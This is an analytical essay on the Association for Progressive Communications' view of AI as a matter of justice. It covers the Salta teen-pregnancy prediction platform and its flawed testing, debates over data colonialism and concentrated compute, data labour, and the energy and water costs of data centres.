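# The Association for Progressive Communications on AI: justice, data extraction and concentrated power

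## APC and its view of AI as a question of justice and development

The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) is an international network of civil society organisations that work on internet access, human rights and technology policy. It has 73 member organisations and 44 associates, active in 74 countries, most of them in the global South, according to APC's (2025) submission to a United Nations working group on discrimination against women and girls. The network dates its work on women's rights online to 1990, and in 1995 its women's programme ran the online communications for organisations following the UN women's conference in Beijing remotely. Much of its work is still about internet access. APC's *Input to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) asks governments for cheap licences and public money so that communities can run their own networks. APC warns in an explainer that "artificial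 intelligence" is a "blanket term" for many kinds of data-driven method.

Much of what people cite as APC's critique of AI comes from its annual report series, Global Information Society Watch (GISWatch). APC produced the 2019 edition, *Artificial intelligence*, with ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression. Invited authors wrote its 40 country reports, three regional reports and eight thematic reports. The Swedish International Development Cooperation Agency and ARTICLE 19 supported the edition, and several authors worked unpaid. According to a disclaimer, the views in it are not necessarily those of the funders, APC or APC's members. A claim in a GISWatch chapter therefore represents only its author's view unless APC repeats it.

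The editors gave contributors a set of questions but no common method. GISWatch's *Preface* (2019) lists the questions: what AI does to vulnerable groups, how it affects privacy or access to work, and what good it does for health, education or the fight against forced labour. A collection built this way can supply detail that a global index would miss, such as which ministry bought a system, whose records went into it and what local law allowed. It can prove that a kind of harm occurs but not show how common it is, because nobody chose the cases at random or counted the systems that worked well, and an author with only one chapter has some reason to pick a system that went wrong.

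In GISWatch's *Introduction* (2019), Vidushi Marda, a lawyer then at ARTICLE 19, uses the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos's definition of "global South". Santos treats the South as a metaphor for the suffering that capitalism and colonialism cause, and for resistance to that suffering. Most of these people live in the southern hemisphere, but the definition also includes undocumented immigrants, unemployed people and ethnic minorities in Europe and North America.

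The term "global South" therefore has two meanings. When APC counts its members there, it means countries. When Marda writes that companies test and impose technology on the global South, she could mean countries or excluded people anywhere, and each claim needs different evidence. Santos's definition also risks circularity, because if the South is defined as the people whom capitalism and colonialism have harmed, finding that they have been harmed adds nothing new. In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) defends the term as a way to build solidarity but concedes that it hides differences in politics, wealth and AI strategy among the countries it covers.

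### Why AI systems go wrong

Marda offers four explanations of flawed AI. The training data may come from an unfair world, so that the system learns the unfairness as fact. The people who build the system may bring their own prejudices to the design. Or nobody may understand its behavior, because its workings are opaque or it relies on a meaningless correlation. The fourth explanation, which applies across the other three, is global power, since a few people build these systems and impose them on others. Marda's example is software used to decide where police patrol. Its records of past crime reflect decades of human choices about what to treat as criminal and which districts to watch. People also make the decisions at each later step, from choosing the problem to using the results.

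Marda also distinguishes three ways of judging AI. Human rights set a minimum standard for every system, and authorities can use an impact assessment to check that a system meets it before they deploy it. Advocates of social justice also want fairness, inclusion and freedom from discrimination. People who start from development ask what AI can do for economic growth and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, often because they fear their country will "miss the AI bus".

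These standards can lead to different judgments of the same system. In the India chapter of GISWatch, Anulekha Nandi of the Digital Empowerment Foundation describes a model that the state of Andhra Pradesh and Microsoft built to predict which pupils would drop out of school. The model used close to 100 variables, drawn from school records, exam results and socioeconomic data from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme. It began as a pilot with about 50,000 pupils and grew to cover five million. An official concerned with development would probably extend it, since head teachers can use it to decide which pupils to counsel. A human rights lawyer would want to stop it, because India then had no data protection law and the state could use such records without informed consent.

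The social justice objection would still hold even if every family agreed. The pilot used data on pupils in the tenth standard, but free midday meals stop after the eighth, and many of the poorest children leave then, so the data did not include them. The model also found that girls were more likely to drop out where schools lacked adequate toilets, and a school can build toilets without scoring any pupil.

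### The Salta case

APC still uses an example from GISWatch's *Decolonising AI* (2019), by Paz Peña, a consultant on technology and gender, and Joana Varon, who directs the organisation Coding Rights. *Decolonising AI* describes how the province of Salta, in northern Argentina, set out to predict school drop-out and teenage pregnancy with the Technological Platform for Social Intervention. The database covered about 12,000 girls and young women aged 10 to 19, and no boys. It recorded their age, neighbourhood, ethnicity, country of origin and disabilities, as well as how many people shared the house and whether it had hot water. In April 2018 the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that one could tell from a name and address, five or six years ahead, which girl was "86% predestined to have a teenage pregnancy".

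Microsoft supplied the machine-learning service, and one of its employees in Argentina, Facundo Davancens, posted the method on the code-sharing site GitHub. The province's Ministry of Early Childhood gathered the data. According to Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio (2023), the ministry's "territorial agents" interviewed people in their homes and recorded GPS positions. Their study, *Predictive puericulture in Argentina*, places the platform in the country's history of eugenics.

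Researchers at LIAA, the University of Buenos Aires's applied AI laboratory, studied the posted method and found three serious faults. Hagerty and colleagues date the analysis, *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies*, to July 2018.

One problem was in how the model was tested. A model has to be tested on cases it was not trained on, since only those show whether it can predict or has only memorized its training data. Pregnant girls were a minority in the data, so Davancens balanced the groups with SMOTE, which makes synthetic cases by copying real ones with small variations. But Davancens did this before randomly splitting the data into training and test sets, so a girl could be in one set and her near-copies in the other. To illustrate the problem, LIAA imagined a model given only first and last names. It could learn nothing about pregnancy, yet it would do very well on a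 test full of the same names. According to Wired's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That 'Predicted' Teen Pregnancy* (2022), the developers claimed that their predictions were correct 98.2 per cent of the time. LIAA concluded that nobody could know the true figure.

The copying also makes pregnancy more common in the test data than in the population, so the results can mislead anyone who acts on them. For example, a hypothetical model might correctly flag 90 per cent of the girls who will become pregnant and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the others. If the test data contain equal numbers of each, nine in ten of its flags are right. But among 1,000 girls of whom 100 will become pregnant, the model would flag 90 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, so half of its flags would be wrong.

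The other two faults were in the data. Families often hide a teenage pregnancy or end it in secret, so a survey will record more pregnancies in some parts of society than in others, whatever the true rates are. Until December 2020, Argentine law allowed abortion only after rape or where the mother's health was at risk, as Peña and Varon note in *Not My AI* (2022), a later report for APC's Feminist Internet Research Network (FIRN). LIAA called the problem of uneven reporting "insurmountable". The second fault was that the survey asked about a girl's home at the same time as it asked about any past or present pregnancy. Forecasting five or six years ahead requires data on how girls lived five or six years before they became pregnant. At best, the model could estimate whether a girl was or had been pregnant.

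Better modeling could have fixed some of these problems, but not all of them. The test is easy to correct by splitting the data first and then copying cases only in the training part. The timing problem could also be fixed, but that would mean following thousands of poor girls for years. Any model that learns from interviews with state agents would still miss the pregnancies hidden from those agents.

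Even a perfect forecast would not have settled how to help the girls it identified. Wired reported that nobody ever made clear what would happen to a girl once the system flagged her, and the database held nothing on contraception or sex education. That omission seems large, because figures from the Sociedad Argentina de Pediatría, the national paediatric society, show that 88.3 per cent of the girls who became pregnant before 15, and 77.2 per cent of those aged 15 to 19, had used no contraception. A good forecast does seem useful for planning home visits, since a poor province has to spend where the need is greatest. That reasoning is weak for sex education, which a national law of 2007 already required for all pupils and which, as Hagerty and colleagues point out, Salta did not provide until 2018.

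Even an accurate system would have left the question of consent unresolved. Officials said that people would submit their data voluntarily, according to TNI (2023). But Ana Pérez Declercq, who directs an observatory on violence against women, told Wired that the families depended on the same ministry for vaccinations and free milk.

Peña and Varon's political reading is less well supported than the technical one. In GISWatch they call the forecast "the perfect excuse" for opponents of abortion to declare legal abortion unnecessary, and they stress the ministry's long work with Fundación CONIN, an anti-abortion charity. Urtubey did oppose legalisation, and he spoke on television the week Congress opened its hearings on it. But the province had joined with Microsoft in June 2017, according to the Eticas Foundation, and most of the data dated from 2016 and 2017. The timing makes it more likely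 that politicians used an existing system in the abortion debate than that the system was built for it. It is not known how much CONIN's founder took part in the design.

Marda's explanation about data from an unfair world clearly fits the skewed survey, but none of her four explanations fits the botched test well. The test was a technical mistake of a kind that trained people also make in rich countries. Power helps to explain why the province carried on after outsiders found the mistake within months. Other Argentine provinces and a municipality in Colombia adopted the system, and Brazil's federal government signed up for a six-month trial in September 2019. Peña and Varon recount in FIRN that when they asked for the margin of error, the ministry replied that it had no information on one, and that the agreement freed Microsoft from responsibility for damage.

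The same report compares how governments handled tools for predicting harm to children. In New Zealand, Rhema Vaithianathan led work on a model to predict at birth which children would suffer maltreatment. The minister, Anne Tolley, wrote "Children are not lab rats" on the briefing paper, and the government never put the model into use. The centre that Vaithianathan co-directs later helped to build a child-risk tool for Chile, where the government refused to release the results of an audit. National wealth does not explain the difference, because the centre also developed a tool for Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. The writer Virginia Eubanks objected that this tool drew its data only from families who use public services, and the county disputed her charge of discrimination. The Pennsylvania case fits Santos's definition of the South better than a geographical one.

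### What APC asks for

APC itself took up the Salta case in 2025, writing that systems to predict teenage pregnancy "have been increasingly deployed" in support of potentially discriminatory policies. It cites Peña and Varon's chapter, but the chapter's evidence that one platform spread to several places does not establish a general trend.

APC set out its general position on AI during the talks on the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital policy that UN members adopted in 2024. APC wrote that it did not deny AI's potential for collective benefit, but that AI currently "replicates the inequalities and oppressions of our world". It said regulation should prohibit any system that poses an unacceptable risk to human rights that nobody can mitigate. The 2025 submission adds a call for a moratorium on the sale and use of high-risk systems until safeguards exist. The prohibition needs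 a body with the power to decide whether a risk can be mitigated, because in a case like Salta the ministry and the laboratory would have given opposite answers.

APC also wants a presumption of algorithmic bias. Usually a person who suspects discrimination has to prove it, often without access to the data or the code. Under a presumption, the operator would have to show that the system treats people fairly. This is the proposal that would have made the most difference in Salta, because the province would have had to produce a valid test before acting on any name. It makes particular sense where courts and regulators are weak. Daniel Mwesigwa, who wrote the Uganda report, told the audience at the launch that APC (2019) held in Berlin not to assume a mature democracy or guaranteed rights. One drawback is that small local developers would carry the same burden as Microsoft with far less money.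 Another is that statisticians have several definitions of fairness, and a model often cannot satisfy them all at once.

The most ambitious idea is to hold AI "in the commons", meaning that its users would govern it together and run it for human and ecological benefit. Public ownership does not by itself create a commons. Salta's platform, for example, belonged to a public programme, but the girls in it had no say. APC names values for commons projects, including consent, autonomy and decentralisation, but does not say who would pay for the computers or settle disputes.

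### The dispute over "AI for development"

The argument has recently focused on a common belief about AI more than on any single system. In *Another false dawn for Africa?*, which APC carried in November 2025, Afro-feminist researcher Bobina Zulfa describes a consensus that AI will somehow bring development to the continent. Governments and donors hold this view and, according to Zulfa, so do civil society and grassroots movements. Zulfa argues that unequal power has shaped Africa's part in the global AI economy so far, so policy should start with the continent's interlocking crises and ask what AI could really do about them.

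Others have made related complaints. Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No* (2026) notes that many national strategies, from Nigeria's to Zimbabwe's, are organised around "development", and argues that this idea fails to protect the people the strategies are meant to serve. Context's *AI will have a huge impact on Africa* describes the similar hopes donors and governments had for computer skills some twenty years ago. Both pieces argue from experience and analogy and do not measure what AI projects have achieved.

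The 2019 edition of GISWatch itself also points to uses of AI that enable rights "in ways that were not easily possible before". In Ghana, which has one doctor per 10,000 patients, a local start-up helps doctors at the largest hospital in West Africa get medical results faster, according to Africa Is Country's *Africa and the AI race* (2025). Bot Populi's *AI is Africa's new development mantra* describes projects that predict crop disease in Nigeria and others that use drought monitoring to anticipate malnutrition. Siddiqi argues in *Africa's Ambitious Machines* that calling Africa unready for AI treats AI as one thing with one set of preconditions. This objection also bears on APC's critique, because much of its evidence from 2019 concerns scoring systems that governments bought, and a crop-disease model or a chatbot may raise quite different problems.

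People in poorer countries also seem keen to use the technology. Agwaibor reports in *Frontier or backwater?* that 93 per cent of Nigerians in Google's *Our Life with AI* survey for 2025 said they used AI to learn or to understand complex topics, 19 percentage points above the global average. The figure measures use rather than optimism, and it comes from a company that sells AI. It is also unlikely to cover people without an internet connection, who numbered 2.7 billion worldwide in 2022, by a count that APC cites.

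Peña and Varon drew on 2016 work by the anthropologist Payal Arora to attack the belief that private firms' use of poor people's data can only do good. In *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024), however, Arora argues that pessimism about technology is a privilege of richer societies, and that young people in the global South have reasons for hope that Western critics overlook.

APC can accept most of this. A Nigerian student who opens a chatbot has chosen it and can close it, whereas a girl in Salta could not leave the database and did not know what a score would lead to. Enthusiasm for AI as a tool does not show that people consent to being sorted by it, or who keeps the profit. Okolo (2025) takes a similar position in *AI is not Africa's savior*, granting that AI has some benefits for African countries but warning governments not to let the hype distract them from other development needs.

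The reply is weaker for systems between the student's chatbot and the ministry's score. Patients do not choose the software that reads their scans, and medical AI could well count as high-risk under APC's proposed moratorium. Where doctors are as scarce as in Ghana, people may die if medical AI is delayed until safeguards are in place, and the proposal includes no way to weigh those deaths against the harm the safeguards would prevent.

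## Data extraction and the concentration of power in a few firms

Safeguards could make a diagnostic tool safer for patients in Ghana without changing who owns it or who keeps the profit. Much of the critique around APC is about ownership, and its central term is "data extraction". This means that a company or government takes data from people or places for its own gain, without giving those people a fair return or a say. A clinic that records a patient's blood pressure to treat them is not extracting data in this sense.

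In its policy on generative AI, APC itself objects that such tools rest on years of work by writers, researchers and artists who did not get proper pay or credit. The larger theories about data extraction and concentrated power come from academics and from authors whom APC invited to write.

### Data colonialism and digital colonialism

Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, argue that companies now appropriate human life in the form of data, much as colonial powers appropriated land and labour. They mean "colonialism" literally. Colonial profits helped make industrial capitalism possible, and Couldry and Mejias expect data extraction to prepare the way for a further stage of capitalism that nobody can yet describe. The companies include data brokers, device makers and logistics firms as well as social media firms. The theory applies to Paris as much as to Nairobi,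 because companies can collect data about people's lives anywhere.

*Digital colonialism* (Kwet, 2019) uses South Africa as a case study to argue that US multinationals control digital infrastructure in the global South, including software, hardware and network connectivity, and that this control lets them collect rent and watch users. *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (Muldoon and Wu, 2023) discusses one of Kwet's examples, the classroom, where pupils who learn on Microsoft's or Google's products come to depend on them and local software firms find it harder to compete.

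Both ideas differ from market dominance. If a competition authority split Google into ten companies that all kept tracking their users, the market would be less concentrated, but Couldry and Mejias would see as much data colonialism as before. Kwet would ask whether South African schools still ran on American software. A company could also dominate accounting software worldwide without collecting any data from its customers.

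Several scholars object to the comparison with colonialism. Segura and Waisbord argued in 2019 that data companies do not use brutal physical violence, and that "data extractivism" adequately describes what they do. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, reply that colonial rulers came to rely on law and science as well as force. They see the core of colonialism as a few claiming the world's resources and justifying the claim by appeal to their own superior reason. Calzati's *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* criticises the theory for treating colonialism as a fixed essence and handling China badly. Halpern, in *Uneven development*, accepts that colonial history shapes data systems but wants scholars to trace particular colonies and archives rather than draw broad analogies between empires and platforms.

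The reply to Segura and Waisbord defines colonialism so broadly that the term no longer requires the feature most people would name first, that the colonised could not refuse. Couldry and Mejias concede that physical violence plays a smaller part today. Their history may still help explain why companies feel entitled to data, but an economic case against the companies does not need it.

### Gurumurthy and Chami's argument

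Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, of the Indian organisation IT for Change, make an economic case of this sort in GISWatch's *Radicalising the AI governance agenda* (2019), although they too speak of "data imperialism". They use the term "intelligence capital" for the advantage a company gets from processing large stores of data, which lets it work more efficiently than its rivals. They argue that a few transnational firms hold most of this capital because those firms have fenced off the valuable data, preventing others from developing competing AI.

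Trade policy then protects the leaders. In trade talks, the US and its allies push for unrestricted flows of data across borders. They also resist demands that companies disclose their source code, though Gurumurthy and Chami read a world trade agreement on investment as still allowing countries to require disclosure as a condition of market access. Data therefore flows out of poorer countries, which come to depend on foreign systems and stay in the low-value parts of world production. Gurumurthy and Chami think it is glib to tell such countries to train their workers and fund start-ups if they have no access to the data the start-ups would need.

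By 2019 governments, companies and campaigners had published dozens of sets of AI ethics principles. In their last premise, Gurumurthy and Chami find that proposals against bias deal only with "misrecognition", the treatment of some people as lesser because of who they are. The proposals ignore "maldistribution", an unjust division of wealth and of the means to produce it. For example, if a foreign lender's model underrates women, an audit can find the bias and the lender can retrain the model, so that women get loans on the same terms as men. But every borrower's repayment history still goes to the lender, which alone can use it to build the next model.

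This premise looks secure, but it is a milder criticism than it sounds, because bias audits aren't meant to redistribute wealth. Governments have tax and competition law for that. The premises about data are more open to doubt.

### What a copy takes away

When a company copies a hospital's scans, the hospital still has them. Couldry and Mejias accept that data are unlike oil. They argue that there is nothing to collect until companies arrange daily life so that it can be recorded, and that people lose their freedom from that arrangement. This is a serious point about autonomy, but Gurumurthy and Chami's argument requires them to show an economic loss.

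Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, used its archive of recordings to build a speech recognition tool for the Māori language and refused to give the data to large technology companies. If it had handed over a copy, it would have kept the archive but lost its bargaining power, and perhaps the users of its own tool. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, the journalist Karen Hao quotes the two people who run the station as saying that companies take their data and try "to sell it back to us as a service".

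The size of such a loss depends on what the community could have done with the data. Te Hiku Media had the skill to build something with its data. A health ministry with no engineers loses less when a company copies its scans, at least for now, and its patients may gain if the company's product is good and cheap. The stronger complaint is that a company that later holds the only large collection and refuses to share it keeps others out, even if the original owners still have their own data.

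### Data or compute

Poorer countries may now lack computing power more than data. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, has no computing power nearby and rents it from data centres outside Africa, according to a 2025 New York Times report that the NZ Herald carried. The connection is faster in the morning, when most American programmers are asleep, so Qhala's staff cram their work into those hours. Nicolás Wolovick, who runs one of Argentina's most advanced AI computing hubs in a converted university room, said top students regularly leave for places with better chips.

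Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud and internet companies will make capital investments of $770 billion this year. The $4 billion that Brazil has pledged for AI projects is about 0.5 per cent of that. Gurumurthy and Chami mentioned the "means to build" digital capability alongside control of data, so their conclusion may still hold. But a country could gain full control of its data and still be unable to train a large model on them.

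Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch converts different chips into a common unit by their rated speed, which is only a rough guide to what they can do, and its data do not include every owner.

Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, use a higher figure. In a joint statement of July 2026, which CIPESA (2026) published, they write that a handful of US and Chinese companies "control over 90% of global AI data center capacity", but they give no source. The figure probably comes from the New York Times report, which made a different claim, that US and Chinese firms operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres *that other companies and institutions use for AI work*.

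That report drew on research by Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu at Oxford. They went through the customer websites of nine cloud providers, three each from the US, China and Europe, and counted the hubs where customers could rent AI computing. American companies had 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. American and Chinese companies together had 126 of the 132, or 95 per cent.

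This is a count of places, so a small hub counts as much as a huge one. TIME reported that an earlier study by the team also left out chips that governments own or that technology companies keep for their own use. The nine providers cover only about 70 per cent of the world market, according to the Oxford paper on compute sovereignty. The true US and Chinese share of capacity could be near 90 per cent, since five American firms alone have 71 per cent. But reaching 90 per cent would take more than a handful of companies, and the coalitions have not shown that the share is that high.

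Figures by location look less extreme. Rystad Energy estimated that the US had 42 per cent of installed data centre capacity of all kinds in 2025, twice mainland China's share (reported in Axios, 2026). American companies also run 48 per cent of data centre projects outside the US, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* by Richardson, Yi and colleagues. World Bank figures for June 2025 show that high-income countries had 77 per cent of the capacity in data centres that rent out space and upper-middle-income countries had 18 per cent, which leaves about 5 per cent for poorer countries.

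### China, Europe and downloadable models

China does not fit a simple division between North and South. The coalitions name Chinese corporations among the dominant ones, yet they describe the result as a transfer of wealth "from the South to the North". Couldry is more consistent. In the introduction to *Resisting Data Colonialism* (2023), by Acevedo, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, he describes the US and China as the two poles of today's colonising power. Kwet writes mainly about American firms and justifies this by their greater influence worldwide.

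China is also relevant to the claim that poorer countries cannot advance. It was poor within living memory, and it restricted foreign platforms while its own grew, which gives some support to Gurumurthy and Chami's view that control over data helps. But China also had more than a billion potential users and a state with money to spend, so its example offers little guidance to Kenya.

Europe is rich but still depends on others for computing power. According to the Carnegie Endowment, all of its major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic. The main divide in compute is therefore between the firms of two countries and nearly everyone else. Wealth still affects how a region can respond. The European Union, for example, has outlined plans to invest €200 billion in AI.

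Downloadable models, the best of them Chinese, weaken the argument further. Anyone with suitable machines can run and adapt them without asking the developer. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by only about four months on Epoch AI's index. A start-up in Lagos can now begin with a capable model that someone else paid to train, which is hard to reconcile with Gurumurthy and Chami's prediction that countries without control of data will "never" create intelligence capital. But the start-up must still rent machines to run the model, often from the same few companies, and it has no right to the next version if the developer stops releasing models for free.

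### Data work and APC's own use of AI

The objection about copying does not apply to labour, because a worker who spends an hour on one task cannot use that hour for anything else. Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled, for instance by marking the pedestrians in a street scene. Content moderators check posts or model outputs for violence and abuse, and have to look at a lot of it. Muldoon and Wu describe an international division of this labour, in which stable, well-paid jobs are concentrated in Western technology hubs while the most precarious and dangerous work goes to poorer countries.

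These jobs can be a bad deal even if, as defenders of the industry may argue, the workers chose them and they pay better than the local alternatives. When workers ask for more, a company can move a labelling contract to another country, where they cannot follow it. A decent local wage also does little for a moderator whom the material has made ill. To show extraction in a particular case, a critic would need to know what the workers earned, what the client paid the contractor, and what care the workers got afterwards. A boycott would fail the workers because it would take away their wages as well.

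APC faces a version of this problem as a publisher. Its policy strongly discourages staff, contractors and contributors from using generative AI to make articles, translations or illustrations for its channels. APC cites the unpaid work behind the tools, their environmental impact, their unreliable sourcing, the falling pay of translators and editors, and their tendency to make everyone write alike.

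APC says its policy will not demand that contributors avoid AI, but it expects them to disclose how much they used it and may decline work that AI mostly or entirely produced. It says it understands the use of AI by authors from the global South who write in a second language and by disabled people who use it as an assistive tool. Neither group is formally exempt from the policy, including the disclosure rule.

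Second-language authors are a difficult case for the wider critique. APC's website exists only in English, Spanish and French, so a writer whose first language is Swahili has to do more work than a British writer. A chatbot reduces that work, but its model was trained on other people's unpaid writing, and a public notice that AI helped may lead some readers to trust the article less. This loss of trust will most often affect the people APC wants to hear from. APC offers proofreading to all its authors, which helps with a finished draft but less with writing one.

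### Proposed remedies

Gurumurthy and Chami put data sovereignty first. States would restrict transfers of data abroad and require companies to store data locally, a policy known as localisation. They could also make companies give up exclusive rights over data of national importance, so that public bodies could pool the data.

Localisation is a problem for a country that has nowhere to process the data. According to the Oxford count, more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. If Kenya strictly forbade data from leaving, Qhala could not train its model on rented foreign machines, and it has none in Kenya. Cassava, an African technology company, is building five data centres across the continent for $500 million and expects them to meet only 10 to 20 per cent of the region's demand for AI.

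Localisation also makes data easier for local police and security services to reach. In Salta and Andhra Pradesh the state supplied the records, so national control over data would not have protected the people in those records. The coalitions try to address this risk by asking for strong personal data protection and a right of communities to steward their own data. The Global Digital Justice Forum also raises community-led stewardship in its submission to the UN, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). But a community and its government can want opposite things. Te Hiku Media claims authority over its recordings for Māori, which is different from a claim by the government of New Zealand.

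Compulsory sharing suits data better than border controls do, because a Kenyan company could use a copy of a platform's traffic data while the platform kept its own. The rule would also directly address the fencing-off of data that Gurumurthy and Chami criticize. It would work best for data about roads or crops. Medical records would need strong protection first, since every extra copy increases the risk of a leak.

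Brookings (2026) rejects full sovereignty as impractical and recommends "managed interdependence". A government would identify the foreign suppliers it relies on for chips, cloud services and models, then spread its purchases and require common standards so that it could switch suppliers. A small country could probably afford this. It would make dependence safer, but most of the profits would still go to the same firms. Those firms also sell "sovereign" products, which Stanford HAI finds increase domestic control but often change the form of the dependence without ending it.

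The coalitions also want states to adopt the proposed UN treaty on transnational corporations without delay. Gurumurthy and Chami wrote in 2019 that corporate influence had slowed the talks, and the treaty was still a proposal in July 2026. It would hold companies responsible for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains, so it could help moderators and labellers employed by distant contractors. It would do less about maldistribution, because a company can respect every worker's rights and still own most of the world's AI chips. The treaty would also bind only the states that join, so it would have limited force without the US and China.

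Public computing power most directly addresses the shortage that Qhala and Wolovick describe. In the joint statement, the coalitions propose a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, with a central hub that would coordinate research centres in many countries and give access to innovators and researchers from developing countries. They also want global commitments to fund AI infrastructure in the South. India already subsidises computing power, and African governments have discussed regional hubs.

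A publicly owned data centre would still depend on chips made mostly by Nvidia, and the US government has used export rules to decide who may buy the best ones. Several months after Kenya's president attended a state dinner in Washington in 2024, the US left Kenya off its list of countries with open access to these chips. The coalitions also do not say who would decide which projects get time on the machines.

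A public computing facility could be useful even if it were less powerful than an American company's, particularly for the small, specialised models that Hao recommends to poorer countries. One survey of the world's largest supercomputers found that Harvard's Kempner Institute has more computing power than all African-owned facilities in Africa combined. By that measure, a public facility as powerful as Kempner's would more than double the African-owned computing power on the continent.

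## The environmental costs of computing and who bears them

A data centre needs electricity, cooling and machines made from mined metals, whoever owns it. APC's *Global Information Society Watch 2020* (2021) examines the environmental effects of digital technology in general, from phones to "smart cities", in 46 country and regional reports and a set of thematic chapters, again by invited authors. It came out in April 2021, before the boom in generative AI. Many of its figures are now out of date, but critics of AI make many of the same arguments today.

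In *Returning to the river*, editor Alan Finlay challenges the belief that technology is "necessarily and automatically a panacea" for environmental crises. He also mentions several examples of technology that helps. Indigenous communities in the Amazon fly drones to spot illegal loggers, and a jeans manufacturer in Tunisia cut its water use by 98 per cent with new washing machines.

The edition's best example of useful AI is PAWS, software that plans patrols for park rangers, which Oliver Poole of the conservation group Space for Giants describes in GISWatch's *Catching the poachers*. If rangers always take the same route, poachers go elsewhere, but rangers who wander at random miss the places with the most animals. PAWS uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions between opponents, to plan routes that are hard to predict but still cover those places. In trials at Queen Elizabeth National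 Park in Uganda, rangers using it saw more animals and more human activity per kilometre than ordinary patrols did. It also directed them to a spot they had never patrolled, where they found an elephant with its tusks cut off and a hidden snare.

These results show what rangers found, but Poole does not estimate how many animals PAWS saved. In Bwindi, another Ugandan park, rangers found 822 snares in March and April 2020, compared with 21 in the same months of 2019. Poole blames the pandemic, which cut off tourist income and restricted rangers' movements. Better routes could not have solved either problem.

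Camila Nobrega and Joana Varon are much more suspicious of technology firms in GISWatch's *Big tech goes green(washing)*. Greenwashing means claiming environmental virtues that a company's conduct does not support. In 2020 Google promised to run on carbon-free energy around the clock by 2030, and Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emitted by the same year. Greenpeace reported in 2020 that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sold cloud computing and AI to oil firms to help them find and extract oil. Some of the companies then said they would stop making AI tools for that purpose. Google's deadline has not passed, but the company reported in 2024 that its 2023 emissions were 48 per cent above their 2019 level, mainly because of data centres and suppliers.

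### The size of the footprint

Critics often fail to distinguish three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that computing has a large environmental footprint, that efficiency will not shrink it, and that the environmental harm falls on people who do not benefit.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the most widely used figures on electricity. According to its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, in 2025. That was about 1.7 per cent of the 28,600 TWh the world used that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). The IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 per cent of world demand. Its newer outlook projects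 roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

Data centres use a small but quickly growing share of the world's electricity. Their consumption rose by 17 per cent in 2025, while total world use grew by 3 per cent. By these figures, data centres accounted for about a twelfth of the growth in world use. Consumption by data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50 per cent.

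In their chapter for APC, Arun Madhavan and Sreekrishna Sankar of the Indian organisation SPACE Kerala cite older, higher forecasts. One estimated that data centres would use between 3 and 13 per cent of the world's electricity by 2030. The IEA's projection is at the bottom of that range. Another projected that digital technology, including phones and networks, will produce 14 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions by 2040. The IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, less than 1 per cent of the world's current carbon dioxide emissions from energy, so phones and networks would have to emit far more than data centres for the total to reach 14 per cent.

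Water follows a similar pattern. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres a year, including the water used to generate their electricity. That is roughly 0.01 per cent of the fresh water that people take from rivers and aquifers, but the global share doesn't measure the effect on people who depend on the same aquifer as a data centre.

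### A dispute in Santiago

In February 2020 Chile's environmental regulator approved a $200 million Google data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. Under the plans, Google could pump up to 169 litres of groundwater a second for cooling, or 14.6 million litres a day, enough for about 97,000 people using 150 litres each. Central Chile had been in drought for a decade, and residents organised against the project.

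In February 2024 an environmental court partly annulled the permit because the regulator had not considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, Google announced it would restart the process with an air-cooled design.

The residents won the dispute over water use, though air cooling usually takes more electricity. The case also shows how much the scope of an environmental assessment matters. Google's project had passed one in 2020, but the regulator did not consider future rainfall until a court ordered it to. A global average of water use would not have helped either side, because the dispute was about one aquifer.

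### Efficiency and total use

In GISWatch's *Bigger, more, better, faster*, Paz Peña sets out the optimists' case. Optimists argue that digital products can replace physical ones, as music files replaced discs, that the digital sector may pollute less than the industries it displaces, and that its tools can help factories and power grids waste less. A 2015 report by the consultancy Accenture for an industry group claimed that digital technology could cut global carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2030.

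Peña replies that the savings have not reduced total consumption, because people make and use ever more devices and services. This is the "ecological paradox" of Peña's title. For example, if a company halved the energy used per query but the number of queries tripled, its total energy use would rise by 50%. Total use would fall only if the number of queries less than doubled.

The example does not show that efficiency caused the increase. Without the engineer's work, three million queries would have taken three million units. If the queries would have tripled anyway, the engineer saved half of that energy. Efficiency raises total energy use only if it attracts so much new use, for instance by making queries cheaper, that the extra use takes more energy than the efficiency saves. Economists call any extra use that efficiency attracts a rebound.

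Real AI systems have become more efficient much faster than in the example. The IEA reports that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If every internet search in the world were a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use. Yet AI data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold while total use rose by half, they must have done roughly 15 times as much comparable work, although the major providers reported only about three times as many users. People now use AI for heavier jobs, such as making video or running agents that work through many steps, which explains part of the difference. One such job can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

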